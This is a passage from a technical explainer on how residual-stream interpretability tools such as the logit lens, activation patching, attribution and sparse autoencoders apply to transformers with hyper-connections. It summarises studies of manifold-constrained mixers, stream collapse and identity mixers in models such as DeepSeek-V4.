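cⱼₖ = rⱼ Mⱼ₋₁…Mₖ₊₁ wₖ

This coefficient is a single number, and the block's input is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Additivity therefore holds once the analyst freezes the read maps, write maps and mixers at their values on one input. As with a frozen normalisation scale, the resulting sum may not predict the effect of an intervention, because deleting one write changes the streams from which later blocks compute their weights.

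A mixer can move part of a write into another stream, shrink it or amplify it, even if no block responds to it. A write is therefore not guaranteed to persist unchanged within a single stream.

However, hyper-connections damage the residual stream view less than a looped model's adapter does, because an adapter can change a write's direction. A mixer multiplies all the coordinates of a stream by the same number, so every stream holds a given block's output along the same line. For the same reason, the virtual weights (the product of one block's output matrix and another's input matrix) still describe which features connect. The coefficient cⱼₖ sets the strength of that connection for each token, and its sign if the mixing weights can be negative.

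### Keeping the mixers from amplifying

If each mixer amplifies its input by 14%, sixty of them in a row amplify it about 2,600 times. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) describe this kind of growth in a 27-billion-parameter model they trained with unconstrained hyper-connections. They multiplied the mixers together and took the product's largest row sum of absolute values, which measures the worst-case amplification of the forward signal, and its largest column sum, which does the same for the gradient. These gains peaked at about 3,000. The training loss and the size of the gradients also jumped at around step 12,000.

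Their remedy, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC), makes each mixer approximately *doubly stochastic*, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to one. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, and no such matrix can increase the overall length of the state, so many can be stacked safely. mHC also keeps read weights between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2, which prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling.

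To build the mixer, the model computes an unconstrained matrix, exponentiates its entries to make them positive, and applies the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. If the exponentiated matrix is [[3, 1], [1, 1]], one sweep gives [[0.60, 0.40], [0.33, 0.67]], whose columns sum to 0.93 and 1.07. After a second sweep the column sums are within 0.005 of one, and further sweeps approach [[0.634, 0.366], [0.366, 0.634]].

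mHC stops after 20 sweeps. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest gain fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6, and the final loss was 0.021 below that of a model with ordinary residual connections. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer.

### The average and the differences

*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026) proves that an exactly doubly stochastic mixer restores an ordinary residual stream inside the wider one. It splits the state into the average of the streams, x̄, and a matrix D of each stream's difference from that average.

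Because the columns of the mixer sum to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total, and so leaves the average alone. Because the rows sum to one, streams that are equal before mixing are equal after it. Neither part leaks into the other, and the update separates into two:

x̄ₗ₊₁ = x̄ₗ + w̄ₗuₗ

Dₗ₊₁ = MₗDₗ + (wₗ − w̄ₗ)uₗ

w̄ₗ is the average of the block's write weights, which is subtracted from each entry of wₗ in the second line. The first line is the standard residual update with a scaled write, so the unrolled sum for the average of the streams has no mixers, and block k's write persists in it at strength w̄ₖ for the rest of the network.

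The differences fade because each mixer reduces the length of D to at most σ₂ times its previous length, where σ₂ is the mixer's second singular value. Li and colleagues show that σ₂ is at most one minus n times the mixer's smallest entry. They describe the extra width as a fading memory that lasts for roughly 1/(1 − σ₂) blocks, which they call its horizon. Guo and colleagues had already noticed the split and the shrinkage in a single layer, but not the rate of shrinkage over many layers.

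For example, suppose there are two streams, every block applies the mixer [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]], and a write of size one goes to the first stream only. The mixer's second singular value is 0.8, so the horizon is five blocks. The last two columns of the table show how much of the write reaches a block that reads mostly from the first stream (weights 0.9 and 0.1) or mostly from the second (0.1 and 0.9).

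| Mixers since the write | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Average | Read mostly from stream 1 | Read mostly from stream 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Real mixers satisfy the theorem's condition only approximately. Each sweep normalizes the rows last, so the row sums are exact and any remaining error is in the column sums, which determine whether mixing preserves the average. Some of the differences between streams therefore carry over into the average, but the average does not carry over into the differences. A gain of 1.6 means that content in one stream can count for 1.6 times its proper share of a later average.

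The error is worst for mixers that preserve differences well, because Sinkhorn–Knopp converges slowly on them. In simulations with four streams, Li and colleagues needed 13 sweeps to bring the column sums to within 0.001 of 1 for a horizon of five blocks, 23 for ten blocks, and 81 for fifty.

### Blocks do not read the average

The theorem would settle most questions about mHC if blocks read the average, but they read a weighted combination of the streams:

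rX = (sum of the read weights) × x̄ + rD

The second term is zero only if all the read weights are equal or all the streams are equal. In the table, the two readers receive a fresh write at strengths that differ by a factor of nine. The difference falls to 19% after ten mixers and 2% after twenty. When the differences shrink this fast, the average approximates connections between distant blocks well, but it can be badly wrong for neighbouring blocks.

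Suppose the model in the three-block worked example has two streams that both start at (1, 0), and the attention head writes (0, 2) to the first stream only. The streams are now (1, 2) and (1, 0), and their average is (1, 1). The next block's neuron turns on only when the second coordinate exceeds 1, so it would be off if the block read the average. If the block reads the first stream, the neuron has a value of 1, but an analyst who followed only the average would conclude that it was off.

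Ablations suggest that real models get most of their benefit from the differences. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and four streams. In some versions, they fixed each read weight at 1/4 or each write weight at 1.

| Read weights | Write weights | Mixer | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary residual stream | | | 1.678 |
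| Fixed | Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 |
| Learned | Fixed | Identity | 1.678 |
| Fixed | Learned | Identity | 1.676 |
| Learned | Learned | Identity | 1.660 |
| Learned | Learned | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Learned | Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 |

The first three rows match because streams that start as copies of the embedding stay identical under either of these mixers if every block writes equally to all of them. The model is then an ordinary transformer that stores its stream four times. In the fourth row the streams differ, but every block reads their average, so the only change from an ordinary model is a scale on each write. That lowers the loss by 0.002, which may be noise. The loss drops by 0.018 once blocks can both create differences between the streams and read them.

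These results also qualify the earlier conclusion that exchange between streams matters most. Xie and colleagues drew it after adding the three maps one at a time, starting with the mixer, which alone gave 0.022 of the total improvement of 0.027. But they did not test read and write maps without a mixer. In Zhang and colleagues' models, either an unconstrained mixer or a pair of learned read and write maps gives most of the gain, so whichever is added first accounts for most of the improvement. Adding a doubly stochastic mixer to learned read and write maps gives almost no further gain.

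### Identity mixers and the models in use

If the mixer adds so little, a designer can leave it out. With an identity mixer, the update is

Xₗ₊₁ = Xₗ + wₗuₗ

Every write now stays in each stream at its original strength, so persistence holds exactly, as it does in a standard transformer. The coefficient between two blocks simplifies to cⱼₖ = rⱼwₖ, the dot product of the later block's read weights and the earlier block's write weights. The blocks in between affect this coefficient only by influencing the later block's weights.

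Other mixers preserve less of the original residual stream view. Li and colleagues prove that permutations, which only reorder the streams, are the only non-negative, doubly stochastic mixers that never shrink a difference between streams. Orthogonal mixers, which allow negative entries, also preserve lengths, but most of them turn part of the streams' average into differences between streams, and vice versa.

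| Mixer | Average of the streams | Differences between streams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | Can grow, shrink or mix with the differences | Can grow, shrink or mix with the average |
| Doubly stochastic | Plain sum of scaled writes | Fade, except under special mixers such as permutations |
| Identity | Plain sum of scaled writes | Persist |
| Orthogonal, in general | Mixes with the differences | Mix with the average; total length is preserved |

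Identity mixers also seem more stable to train. In a stress test on 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the usual learning rate, Zhang and colleagues saw gradient spikes of about 1.9 million with mHC and no such spikes with identity mixers.

Large models now use both kinds. The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) specifies mHC with four streams and 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp sweeps for both the Flash model (284 billion parameters) and the Pro model (1.6 trillion). Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, which has 770 billion parameters and 78 layers, uses four streams with "identity Hyper-Connections", according to its model card. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a related design called Gated Residual. LMSYS (2026), whose members develop software for running such models, says it widens the residual stream as hyper-connections do, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) lists gated residual branches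 among the model's main components.

*Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a stream of the usual width into several parts instead of widening the state as hyper-connections do. This saves memory but keeps only some of the benefit.

### Which stream is which

Stream numbers are arbitrary. If an analyst swaps streams 1 and 2 and reorders the read maps, write maps, mixers and the weights that compute them to match, the model produces the same output. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) call this a permutation symmetry in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*. Four streams have 24 equivalent orderings, so stream 2 in one training run need not correspond to stream 2 in another. Researchers therefore have to match streams by content before comparing two models.

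In models with learned mixers, the stream labels are also arbitrary at each depth. An analyst can swap two streams at block 20 alone and adjust the mixers before and after it to compensate. Calling something "stream 2" at both block 5 and block 20 therefore makes sense only if the mixers between them mostly keep each stream in its place, which has to be measured. Identity mixers remove this freedom because a swap at one depth would have to apply at every depth.

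When the weights in the original unconstrained design don't depend on the input, any invertible n × n matrix can recombine the streams between two blocks without changing the model's output, if the surrounding maps undo it. Elhage and colleagues described the same kind of freedom for the coordinates of an ordinary stream. Individual streams therefore need not be meaningful units. mHC's constraints rule out most such recombinations but still allow the streams to be relabelled.

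### Pooling the streams for the output

The unembedding takes one vector, so Zhu and colleagues sum the n streams at the end. The sum is n times the average, and the final normalisation removes the factor of n. If the mixers are exactly doubly stochastic or the identity, the logits then depend only on the final average, and direct logit attribution is almost as simple as in a pre-LN model. Each block's output has the coefficient w̄ₖ in that average, and the analyst freezes the final scale as usual.

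DeepSeek-V4 pools differently. According to an architecture guide by Raschka, a separate learned head combines its four streams into one vector before the final normalisation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuses the read weights that its last block produced. If p is the row of pooling weights, the coefficient of block k's output is

p M_L₋₁…Mₖ₊₁ wₖ

and differences that survive to the end also affect the logits. In the two-stream example, suppose the pooling weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A unit write to the first stream counts for 0.9 if the last block makes it and 0.54 if ten mixers follow, while the average would give 0.5 in both cases. Attribution by the average would therefore be most wrong for the last few blocks.

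The logit lens needs a similar choice, because an intermediate state has several vectors to decode. One way to choose, based on the lens's definition, is to set all later writes to zero, as Sandmann and colleagues did for a post-LN chess network. The later mixers still apply, followed by the pooling weights. If many doubly stochastic mixers remain, they remove the differences between streams, and the result is close to the average. Near the output, the pooling weights matter more. With identity mixers, the pooling weights apply directly at every depth.

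### What each tool has to specify

In a standard transformer, "the residual stream at layer 10" refers to one vector per token. With hyper-connections, the phrase could refer to any one of several streams, their average, all of them together, or the combination that the next block reads.

| Tool | What the researcher now has to specify |
| --- | --- |
| Logit lens | How to combine the streams before decoding |
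| Tuned lens | Whether the trained map takes one combined vector or all the streams |
| Direct logit attribution | Each write's frozen coefficient through the mixers and the pooling |
| Virtual weights | The coefficient cⱼₖ for the token in question |
| Activation patching | Which streams to replace, and whether later maps adjust to the patch |
| Steering | How much of the vector to add to each stream |
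| Sparse autoencoder | Whether to train on one stream, the average, all the streams or a block's input |
| Crosscoder | Whether the streams at one depth count as separate sites |

The theorem helps predict how a steering vector spreads across the streams. If the vector is added equally to every stream, the mixers pass it on unchanged because there are no differences to average out. This holds even after a limited number of sweeps, since it depends only on the row sums. If a vector v is added to just one of four streams, its strength in nearby blocks depends on their read weights. Under exact doubly stochastic mixing, it eventually settles at about v/4 in every stream.

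Patching all the streams together carries over the complete state in the original design and in DeepSeek-V4, where each block computes its maps from the streams it receives. Two newer designs also pass a small amount of information between blocks outside the streams. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, each block reads the streams using weights that the previous block computed. If a researcher replaces all four streams between two blocks, the second block still uses read weights from the original run, so a complete patch has to include those four weights for each token.

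SimpleHC, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, computes the read and write maps for four consecutive blocks from the streams at the start of the group. This cuts the extra training time from about 7% to 2.4% in their widest model. It also keeps a patch inside a group from changing that group's remaining maps, so an analyst doesn't have to freeze them. Patching at the boundary between groups avoids the side path.

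## What trained hyper-connection models do with their streams

Hyper-connections let a model keep several different vectors for each token, but a trained model may not use them all. A model with four streams could spread its computation across them, or it could send nearly everything through one and be close to an ordinary transformer with three spare vectors. Lenses, patches and features need different treatment in the two cases, and distinguishing the cases requires measurements on trained models.

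### One stream or several

Alimaskina and colleagues trained small models with mHC-lite, a version of mHC that builds each mixer as a weighted average of the 24 possible reorderings of four streams. This makes the mixer exactly doubly stochastic. Their medium model has 12 layers and 120 million parameters, and their large one has 24 layers and 360 million.

In the medium model, one stream supplied most of what the blocks read, received most of what they wrote, and became much longer than the other three in the deeper layers. Alimaskina and colleagues call this *stream collapse* and suggest that it reinforces itself. All four streams start as copies of the embedding, so a small early advantage decides which one receives more writes. Those writes make the stream longer, so it makes up more of what later blocks read, even if the read weights stay the same.

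They also trained a crosscoder on the four streams at every second layer. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate output vector for each stream, and they assigned each feature to the stream where its vector was longest. Most features belonged to stream 3 in the earliest layers and to stream 2, the dominant one, from layer 4 onwards. However, a crosscoder needs longer output vectors to reconstruct a longer stream, so this result partly repeats the finding about length unless the researcher rescales the streams first. Another of their probes, which measures how sharply a stream's path turns from one token to the next, doesn't have this problem. On that measure, the dominant stream had the smoothest path over many layers.

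The much larger, 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows a different pattern. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, a paper from Huawei, reports the model's read and write weights at all 86 blocks. It counts the streams in use by rescaling the four weights to sum to one and taking the inverse of the sum of their squares. Equal weights give a count of 4, and a single non-zero weight gives 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

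The average count was 2.0 for reads and 1.8 for writes. Within a text, most tokens had the same top stream at a given block (87% for reads and 90% for writes), so the choice depends more on the block than on the token. The top stream changed with depth. For reads, it was stream 0 or 1 at 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 at 36 of the 42 blocks after that. At 38% of blocks, the block read mostly from one stream and wrote mostly to another.

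The streams also held different content. From layer 1 onwards, the average cosine similarity between two streams was 0.404, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Even streams with little weight at a block pointed in different directions from the others.

These two accounts differ less than the phrases "one dominant stream" and "shifting use" suggest. The leading stream for features also changed once in the small model, and a count of two streams out of four in the large model is still uneven use. The remaining difference could come from model size, but nobody has varied size alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also has expert layers and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 billion for the small model.

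Alimaskina and colleagues repeated their measurements with ordinary mHC and 2, 4, 8 or 16 streams. The imbalance appeared every time, so mHC-lite is not the cause. It was strongest with two streams and mildest with sixteen. Longer training remains a possible explanation. When they quadrupled the training text to 5.2 billion tokens, exchange between streams grew slowly but stayed weak, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on about 6,000 times that much text. Analysts should expect a new model to use its streams unevenly, but they can't predict which form the imbalance will take.

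### Making the streams different

If collapse begins because the streams start as identical copies, making the copies slightly different should weaken it. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this with *Learned Stream Scaling*, which multiplies each coordinate of each copy of the embedding by a separate learned number that starts near one. This adds only 3,072 parameters to the medium model. The streams' lengths became much more even, and perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.29 in the large one.

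The medium model's loss improved by about 0.022 nats. This is unlikely to be chance, because five runs of the unmodified model with different random seeds ended within 0.0032 nats of each other. With two and four times as much training text, perplexity improved by 0.53 and 0.40 respectively. The scaling also changes what the first blocks receive, so these gains don't establish that collapse held the original model back.

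A stronger way to separate the streams is to train them for different purposes. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added mHC to ModernBERT, a pretrained encoder, and fine-tuned it for search with two objectives. One rewarded exact word matches and the other rewarded matches in meaning. In the specialised version, each objective used its own half of the final streams, while in the control both used the average of all the streams.

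With four streams, specialisation raised the average score on 13 search benchmarks from 0.441 to 0.453, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose on nine benchmarks and fell on four. Internally, the specialised model and the control were similar until the last few layers. In those layers, the specialised model's streams with different objectives diverged to a cosine similarity of about 0.26, while two streams with the same objective stayed at about 0.99. In the control, all four streams remained nearly identical throughout.

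So streams don't necessarily diverge just because the architecture allows it. However, these models started from a single-stream network and trained for only one pass over 90,000 pairs, and longer training might have separated the control's streams too. Among the specialised streams, the MLPs in the last layers came to read more from the word-matching streams and write more to the meaning streams, so a researcher who looked only at where a block writes would have misjudged which information it uses.

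### Removing parts of a finished model

Routing weights don't show how much a model depends on its routing, so the Huawei researchers altered DeepSeek-V4-Flash without retraining it. In some runs they kept only each token's two or three largest read or write weights at every block and scaled these up to preserve the total. In others they replaced each mixer with either the identity, which leaves the streams unmixed, or its average over a sample of web text.

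| Change | Perplexity | Average score on six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.16 | 84.2% |
| Three largest read weights | 11.42 | 83.8% |
| Three largest write weights | 11.46 | 84.2% |
| Two largest read weights | 12.51 | 81.3% |
| Two largest write weights | 12.72 | 77.6% |
| Identity mixers, layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 84.3% |
| Identity mixers, layers 0–21 | 15.78 | |
| Identity mixers, all layers | 15.88 | 80.9% |
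| Average mixers, layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 84.0% |

Dropping the smallest weight raised perplexity by less than 3%, but dropping the two smallest raised it by 12% to 14%, so a count of about two streams per block doesn't mean that two are enough. No stream can be deleted entirely, because the stream with the least weight differs from block to block.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to which simplification does more damage. Keeping only two write weights raised perplexity by 14% and cut accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K from 95.8% to 58.2%. Removing all mixing raised perplexity by 42% but left GSM8K accuracy at 91.2%. A researcher who simplifies the routing before studying a behaviour therefore has to test that behaviour directly.

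The mixers matter mostly in the first half of the network. Replacing the mixers in layers 22 to 42 with the identity raised perplexity by 1.9%, while the same change in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. Replacing the early mixers with their averages raised it by only 0.2%. The early layers need to mix the streams in a particular way, but that mixing hardly has to change from token to token.

### Attribution with fixed mixers

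This last result makes attribution easier. The coefficient between two blocks, cⱼₖ, includes every mixer between them. If the mixers vary from token to token, an analyst has to multiply them again for each token, and an intervention can make the frozen values wrong.

If constant mixers reproduce the model's behaviour, both problems shrink. The product of the mixers between any two blocks is then a fixed 4 × 4 matrix, so the analyst computes it only once for each of the 3,655 pairs of blocks. Only the read and write weights still depend on the individual token. Interventions can't alter a constant mixer, so freezing the mixers no longer adds error to predictions about the simplified model.

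The simplified model is still an approximation, and a small error in each mixer grows when many mixers are multiplied together. Suppose two streams exchange 8% of their content at each mixer for one token, while the average is 10%. After ten mixers, 17% of any difference between the streams remains for that token, whereas the average mixers would leave 11%. The averages also came from web text, and code or mathematics may need different ones. The Huawei study didn't fix the read and write weights, so it doesn't show that those can be treated as constants too.

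### Training without mixing

Several groups removed mixing before training rather than after. Alimaskina and colleagues fixed all the mixers to the identity except those in every sixth layer. Agarwal and colleagues retrained their search models with identity mixers everywhere.

*cmHC* (2026) compares mHC with four unmixed streams in small GPT-2-style models. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (*Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, 2026) added four streams to the already trained OLMo-2-1B and trained only the routing.

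| Model | Measure | Learned mixers | Identity mixers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alimaskina and colleagues, medium | Perplexity | 26.22 | 25.93 |
| Alimaskina and colleagues, large | Perplexity | 24.51 | 24.54 |
| *cmHC*, 360 million parameters | Loss | 3.192 | 3.191 |
| Oldenburg and colleagues | Loss | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, specialised | Search score (higher is better) | 0.453 | 0.455 |
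| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed after training | Perplexity | 11.16 | 15.88 |

Only the last model performs worse, and it is the only one that was trained with mixing and then had it removed. The same thing happened when researchers rewired an already trained Llama model in the ladder layout, which ruined its arithmetic until further training repaired it. The first five rows are evidence that a designer can leave mixing out, but they don't justify ignoring the mixers in a model that already has them.

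Two of the comparisons are less clear than they appear in the table. On C4, a collection of web text that Alimaskina and colleagues didn't train on, their large mHC-lite model did worse with identity mixers (perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15), while their large mHC model did better (perplexity fell from 55.39 to 51.38). These changes of 7% to 8% in opposite directions look more like unstable scores on unfamiliar text than an effect of mixing.

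In a separate test by Oldenburg and colleagues, identity mixers raised the loss from 1.32 to 1.36, the reverse of their main result. The read and write maps mattered more. Fixing the reads to an even average raised the loss to 1.46, and fixing the writes to be equal raised it to 1.43. Fixing both kept the streams identical and raised the loss to 2.00, the same as for the model before fine-tuning.

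*cmHC*, by contrast, treats near-identity mixers as a fault that wastes the extra streams, and calls it *under-mixing*. Its remedy keeps mixers from reaching the identity. At the usual setting, each stream keeps at most 97% of its own content and receives at least 1% from each of the other three. Applying the remedy to only the first two blocks gave the smallest of three small models a validation loss of 3.469, compared with 3.474 with unmixed streams. In the largest, the difference was 0.0005, well within the variation between runs.

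Too much mixing did more harm. When every block of the 360-million-parameter model had to pass on at least 10% to each of the other streams, the loss rose to 3.217, about halfway back to the 3.244 of an ordinary single-stream model. If under-mixing is a fault, its effect on the loss has been small so far. The remedy also helped in larger models, but with 6 billion parameters its lead over mHC was 0.002 at the end of training. The lead of 0.016 with 300 billion parameters was measured at step 2,000, very early in training.

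### Fading differences and near-identity mixers

In theory, doubly stochastic mixers preserve the average of the streams while the differences between streams fade with depth. How quickly they fade depends on the mixers, and a mixer near the identity barely reduces them. The theory is therefore compatible with a 43-layer network whose four streams still point in different directions at the end.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mixers' average distance from the identity gives an estimate of how long differences between streams last. Each stream keeps about 91% of its own content at a mixer in layers 0 to 21, and about 98% in layers 22 to 42. If the rest came equally from the other three streams, differences would last for roughly 8 blocks in the first half and 42 in the second. The second half has 42 blocks, so a difference present at its start could still matter at the output, while early blocks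 affect distant ones mainly through the streams' average. These estimates are rough because a few blocks do most of the early mixing. Blocks also keep creating new differences by writing unequally to the streams.

Other trained models mix their streams more. Li and colleagues point to the 27-billion-parameter mHC model of Xie and colleagues, where many entries of a single mixer lie between 0.05 and 0.5. In products of 30 or more of those mixers, all entries lie between about 0.17 and 0.35, close to the 0.25 of a plain average. Even if the smallest entry of every mixer were only 0.02, at most 9% of a difference between streams would remain after 30 mixers. An analyst could therefore treat distant connections in that model as running through the average alone, but it would be a mistake to do so in the second half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

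It is less clear why some models stay near the identity. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found the same tendency in three designs trained at 750 million parameters. The largest entry in each row of a mixer was typically between 0.90 and 1, and the streams were about as similar to each other as in a model with identity mixers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the constraint is responsible, because a doubly stochastic mixer can't exchange content between streams without shrinking the differences between them, unless it only reorders the streams. A model that needs those differences therefore has to avoid mixing.

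Training could also fail to move the mixers. Li and colleagues prove that under idealised gradient descent, the closer a mixer is to a reordering of the streams, the more slowly it can change. Many models start their mixers at the identity, which is one such reordering. The proof may not carry over to real training, because practical optimisers such as Adam rescale their updates. However, *cmHC* reports that mixers that start near a different reordering stay near it, which supports this explanation.

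That observation fits both explanations, however. The read and write maps can compensate for any reordering of the streams at each block, so a model gains nothing by switching from one reordering to another. Mixers that start far from any reordering are more informative. Oldenburg and colleagues started some mixers as an even average of all the streams, which erases the differences between them. These mixers moved to an identity-like pattern within 3,000 steps, which slow learning can't explain.

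The four-stream mixers in the search models started with an average of 0.48 on the diagonal. That average stayed there in the control, but in the specialised model it rose to about 0.8 in the last layers, where the streams had come to differ. When all streams are the same, mixing has no effect on the output, so training has nothing to correct. Together, these results favour Liu and colleagues' explanation for mixers that move. Slow learning may still be part of why so many other mixers stay at the identity.

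### Similar streams are not interchangeable

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested how well one stream can substitute for another in a model with 36 layers, four streams and 781 million parameters. One layer at a time, they set two streams to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the change this reversed. Throughout, they held the mixing matrices at their values from the unaltered run.

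| Stream left at zero | Restoring 0 | Restoring 1 | Restoring 2 | Restoring 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | 58.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 84.4% | | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 58.5% | | 71.5% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 66.6% | 72.8% | |

The model depends least on stream 1. When that stream stays at zero, restoring any other stream undoes more than 80% of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 are similar by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. But when both were set to zero, restoring stream 3 undid 82.4% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 undid only 66.6%. CKA ignores the overall size of the vectors and how much weight the blocks give them, so two streams can match closely even when one matters far more to the model's performance.

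CKA can also miss differences in content. In Agarwal and colleagues' specialised models, it stayed close to 1 throughout, even in the last layers, where the cosine similarity between streams with different objectives had dropped to about 0.26.

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant because, after streams are set to zero, restoring either one alone undoes most of the damage (80.6% and 74.8%). These percentages don't quite establish redundancy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams push the logits in the same direction by the same amount, and neither can replace the other's contribution. Restoring one halves the error and cuts the divergence to a quarter, which counts as 75% recovery. If each stream could fully replace the other, restoring one would give close to 100%. Setting whole streams to zero is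 a large change, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but the reported results are too close to the 75% expected from simple addition to prove redundancy.

Patching single streams with activations from a prompt that differed in one word had larger effects for streams 0 and 2 than for streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 continued to affect the output into the middle layers. This looks like something between collapse and even use of the streams. The model was trained on only about 3.2 billion tokens and got just 65 of 21,919 facts right in a standard test set, so it may not use its streams the way a fully trained model would.

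### Decoding one stream at a time

Applying the logit lens to each stream separately gives four readings, any of which may differ from the model's prediction. For example, take a simpler case with two streams and two tokens, A and B. The first stream gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 0, and the second gives A 1 and B 3. If the model pools the streams at the end with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 2 and B scores 2.4, so the model favors B even though the first stream favors A.

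If no mixers remain, A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.4, so the answer is B. If ten mixers remain, each exchanging 10% between the streams, the effective weights become 0.47 and 0.53, and A scores 3.3 to B's 1.6. The same two vectors therefore give different answers at different depths, and the disagreement between the separate lenses does not show which token is ahead.

Oldenburg and colleagues decoded each stream of their fine-tuned model separately and found no specialisation on prompts where the model was confident. They also switched off the routing of one stream at a time on a few kinds of prompt, including subject–verb agreement and capitals of countries. Which stream mattered most varied with the prompt, and they saw little sign of a dominant one. This suggests that the streams' roles vary, but they tested too few prompts to identify those roles.

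An informal replication compared one mHC model, one mHC-lite model and one ordinary transformer. On a sample prompt, three of the four mHC streams decoded to the same final word, while the mHC-lite streams decoded to different words. Ablating some heads had the effect expected of previous-token heads, although their attention was concentrated on a few positions rather than on the previous token.

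These comparisons use a single run of each design, so any of the differences could come from the random seed. Alimaskina and colleagues' five seeds gave closely matching losses, but models with equal losses can still organise their streams differently. The result about heads also has a simpler explanation. If removing a head hurts predictions on a sentence that needs information about the previous token, the head matters for that sentence, but it may do a different job from a head that attends one token back. Until someone traces what such heads read and write, attention patterns remain the better test of whether to call them previous-token heads.

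### A procedure for lenses, patches and features

These results suggest an order of work for a model with several streams.

1. Record the read weights, write weights and mixers at every block, on text similar to the text under study. Where a mixer is far from the identity, don't assume that "stream 2" before it and "stream 2" after it are the same stream.

2. Replace the mixers with their averages and rerun the model. Check both the loss and the behaviour of interest. If both hold up, use the averages to compute the coefficients between blocks, and take the read and write weights from each token. Otherwise freeze everything token by token.

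3. For a logit lens, carry the streams through the remaining mixers with no further writes, pool them as the model does, then normalise and unembed. Readings from single streams can supplement this, along with the weight that each stream has in the pooled vector.

4. To find out what a particular block knows, decode or probe the combined vector that it reads. A stream can contain information that the block gives almost no weight.

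5. Start activation patching with all the streams together, including any routing weights that the architecture carries over from an earlier block. Then patch single streams and pairs. Run each patch once with the later maps frozen and once with them free to respond. The difference between the two runs is the part of the effect that works through routing.

6. Patch with activations from another prompt instead of zeros, which the model never encounters in normal use. Report changes in logits next to any KL divergence, since percentages of a squared quantity are easy to misread.

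7. Train a sparse autoencoder on a block's input if the question is what the block responds to. If the question is where the model stores a feature, train a crosscoder on all the streams after scaling them to the same average length. Then remove the feature from one stream at a time to see whether later blocks use that copy.

8. Before crediting a finding to hyper-connections, look for it in a second training run and in an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Match the streams of the two runs by their content.

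## Layers that choose among earlier layers' outputs

Hyper-connections widen the path between layers into several streams, but each stream is still a running mixture, so a block can't recover a particular earlier output from it. Some designs instead keep early outputs separate so that later blocks can use them directly. The simplest ones apply fixed weights or carry a single early signal forward. *Attention residuals* go furthest, because each block computes its own weights over all the earlier outputs for each token, and the model no longer keeps one running vector.

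### Fixed weights over earlier outputs

Write v₀ for the embedding, vᵢ for the output of block i, and zₗ for the input to block l. DenseFormer, a design from 2024, computes

zₗ = Σᵢ aₗᵢvᵢ

where the sum runs over every i below l. Training sets the weights a, which are then the same for every token. In a standard transformer, all of them equal one.

Each block's input is still an exact weighted sum of earlier outputs, and an analyst needs to freeze only the normalisation scales. The virtual weight between two blocks is the usual one multiplied by a constant. However, a write is no longer guaranteed to persist, because it can enter one block at a strength of 0.9 and the next at 0.1 without any block having cancelled it.

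The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI compared several such designs in *Attention Residuals* (2026). In a 16-layer model, DenseFormer reached a loss of 1.767 and an ordinary residual stream reached 1.766, so giving up persistence brought no improvement in that comparison.

### Side paths for early values and embeddings

*Value residuals* reach back to one early layer. Each later attention layer mixes its own value vectors with those of the first:

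uₗ′ = λₗuₗ + μₗu₁

Here uₗ is a token's value vector at attention layer l, and λ and μ are fixed or learned numbers. Every block still adds its output to the stream with a coefficient of one, so additivity and persistence hold. The single-channel property fails because u₁ reaches layer l without passing through the streams in between.

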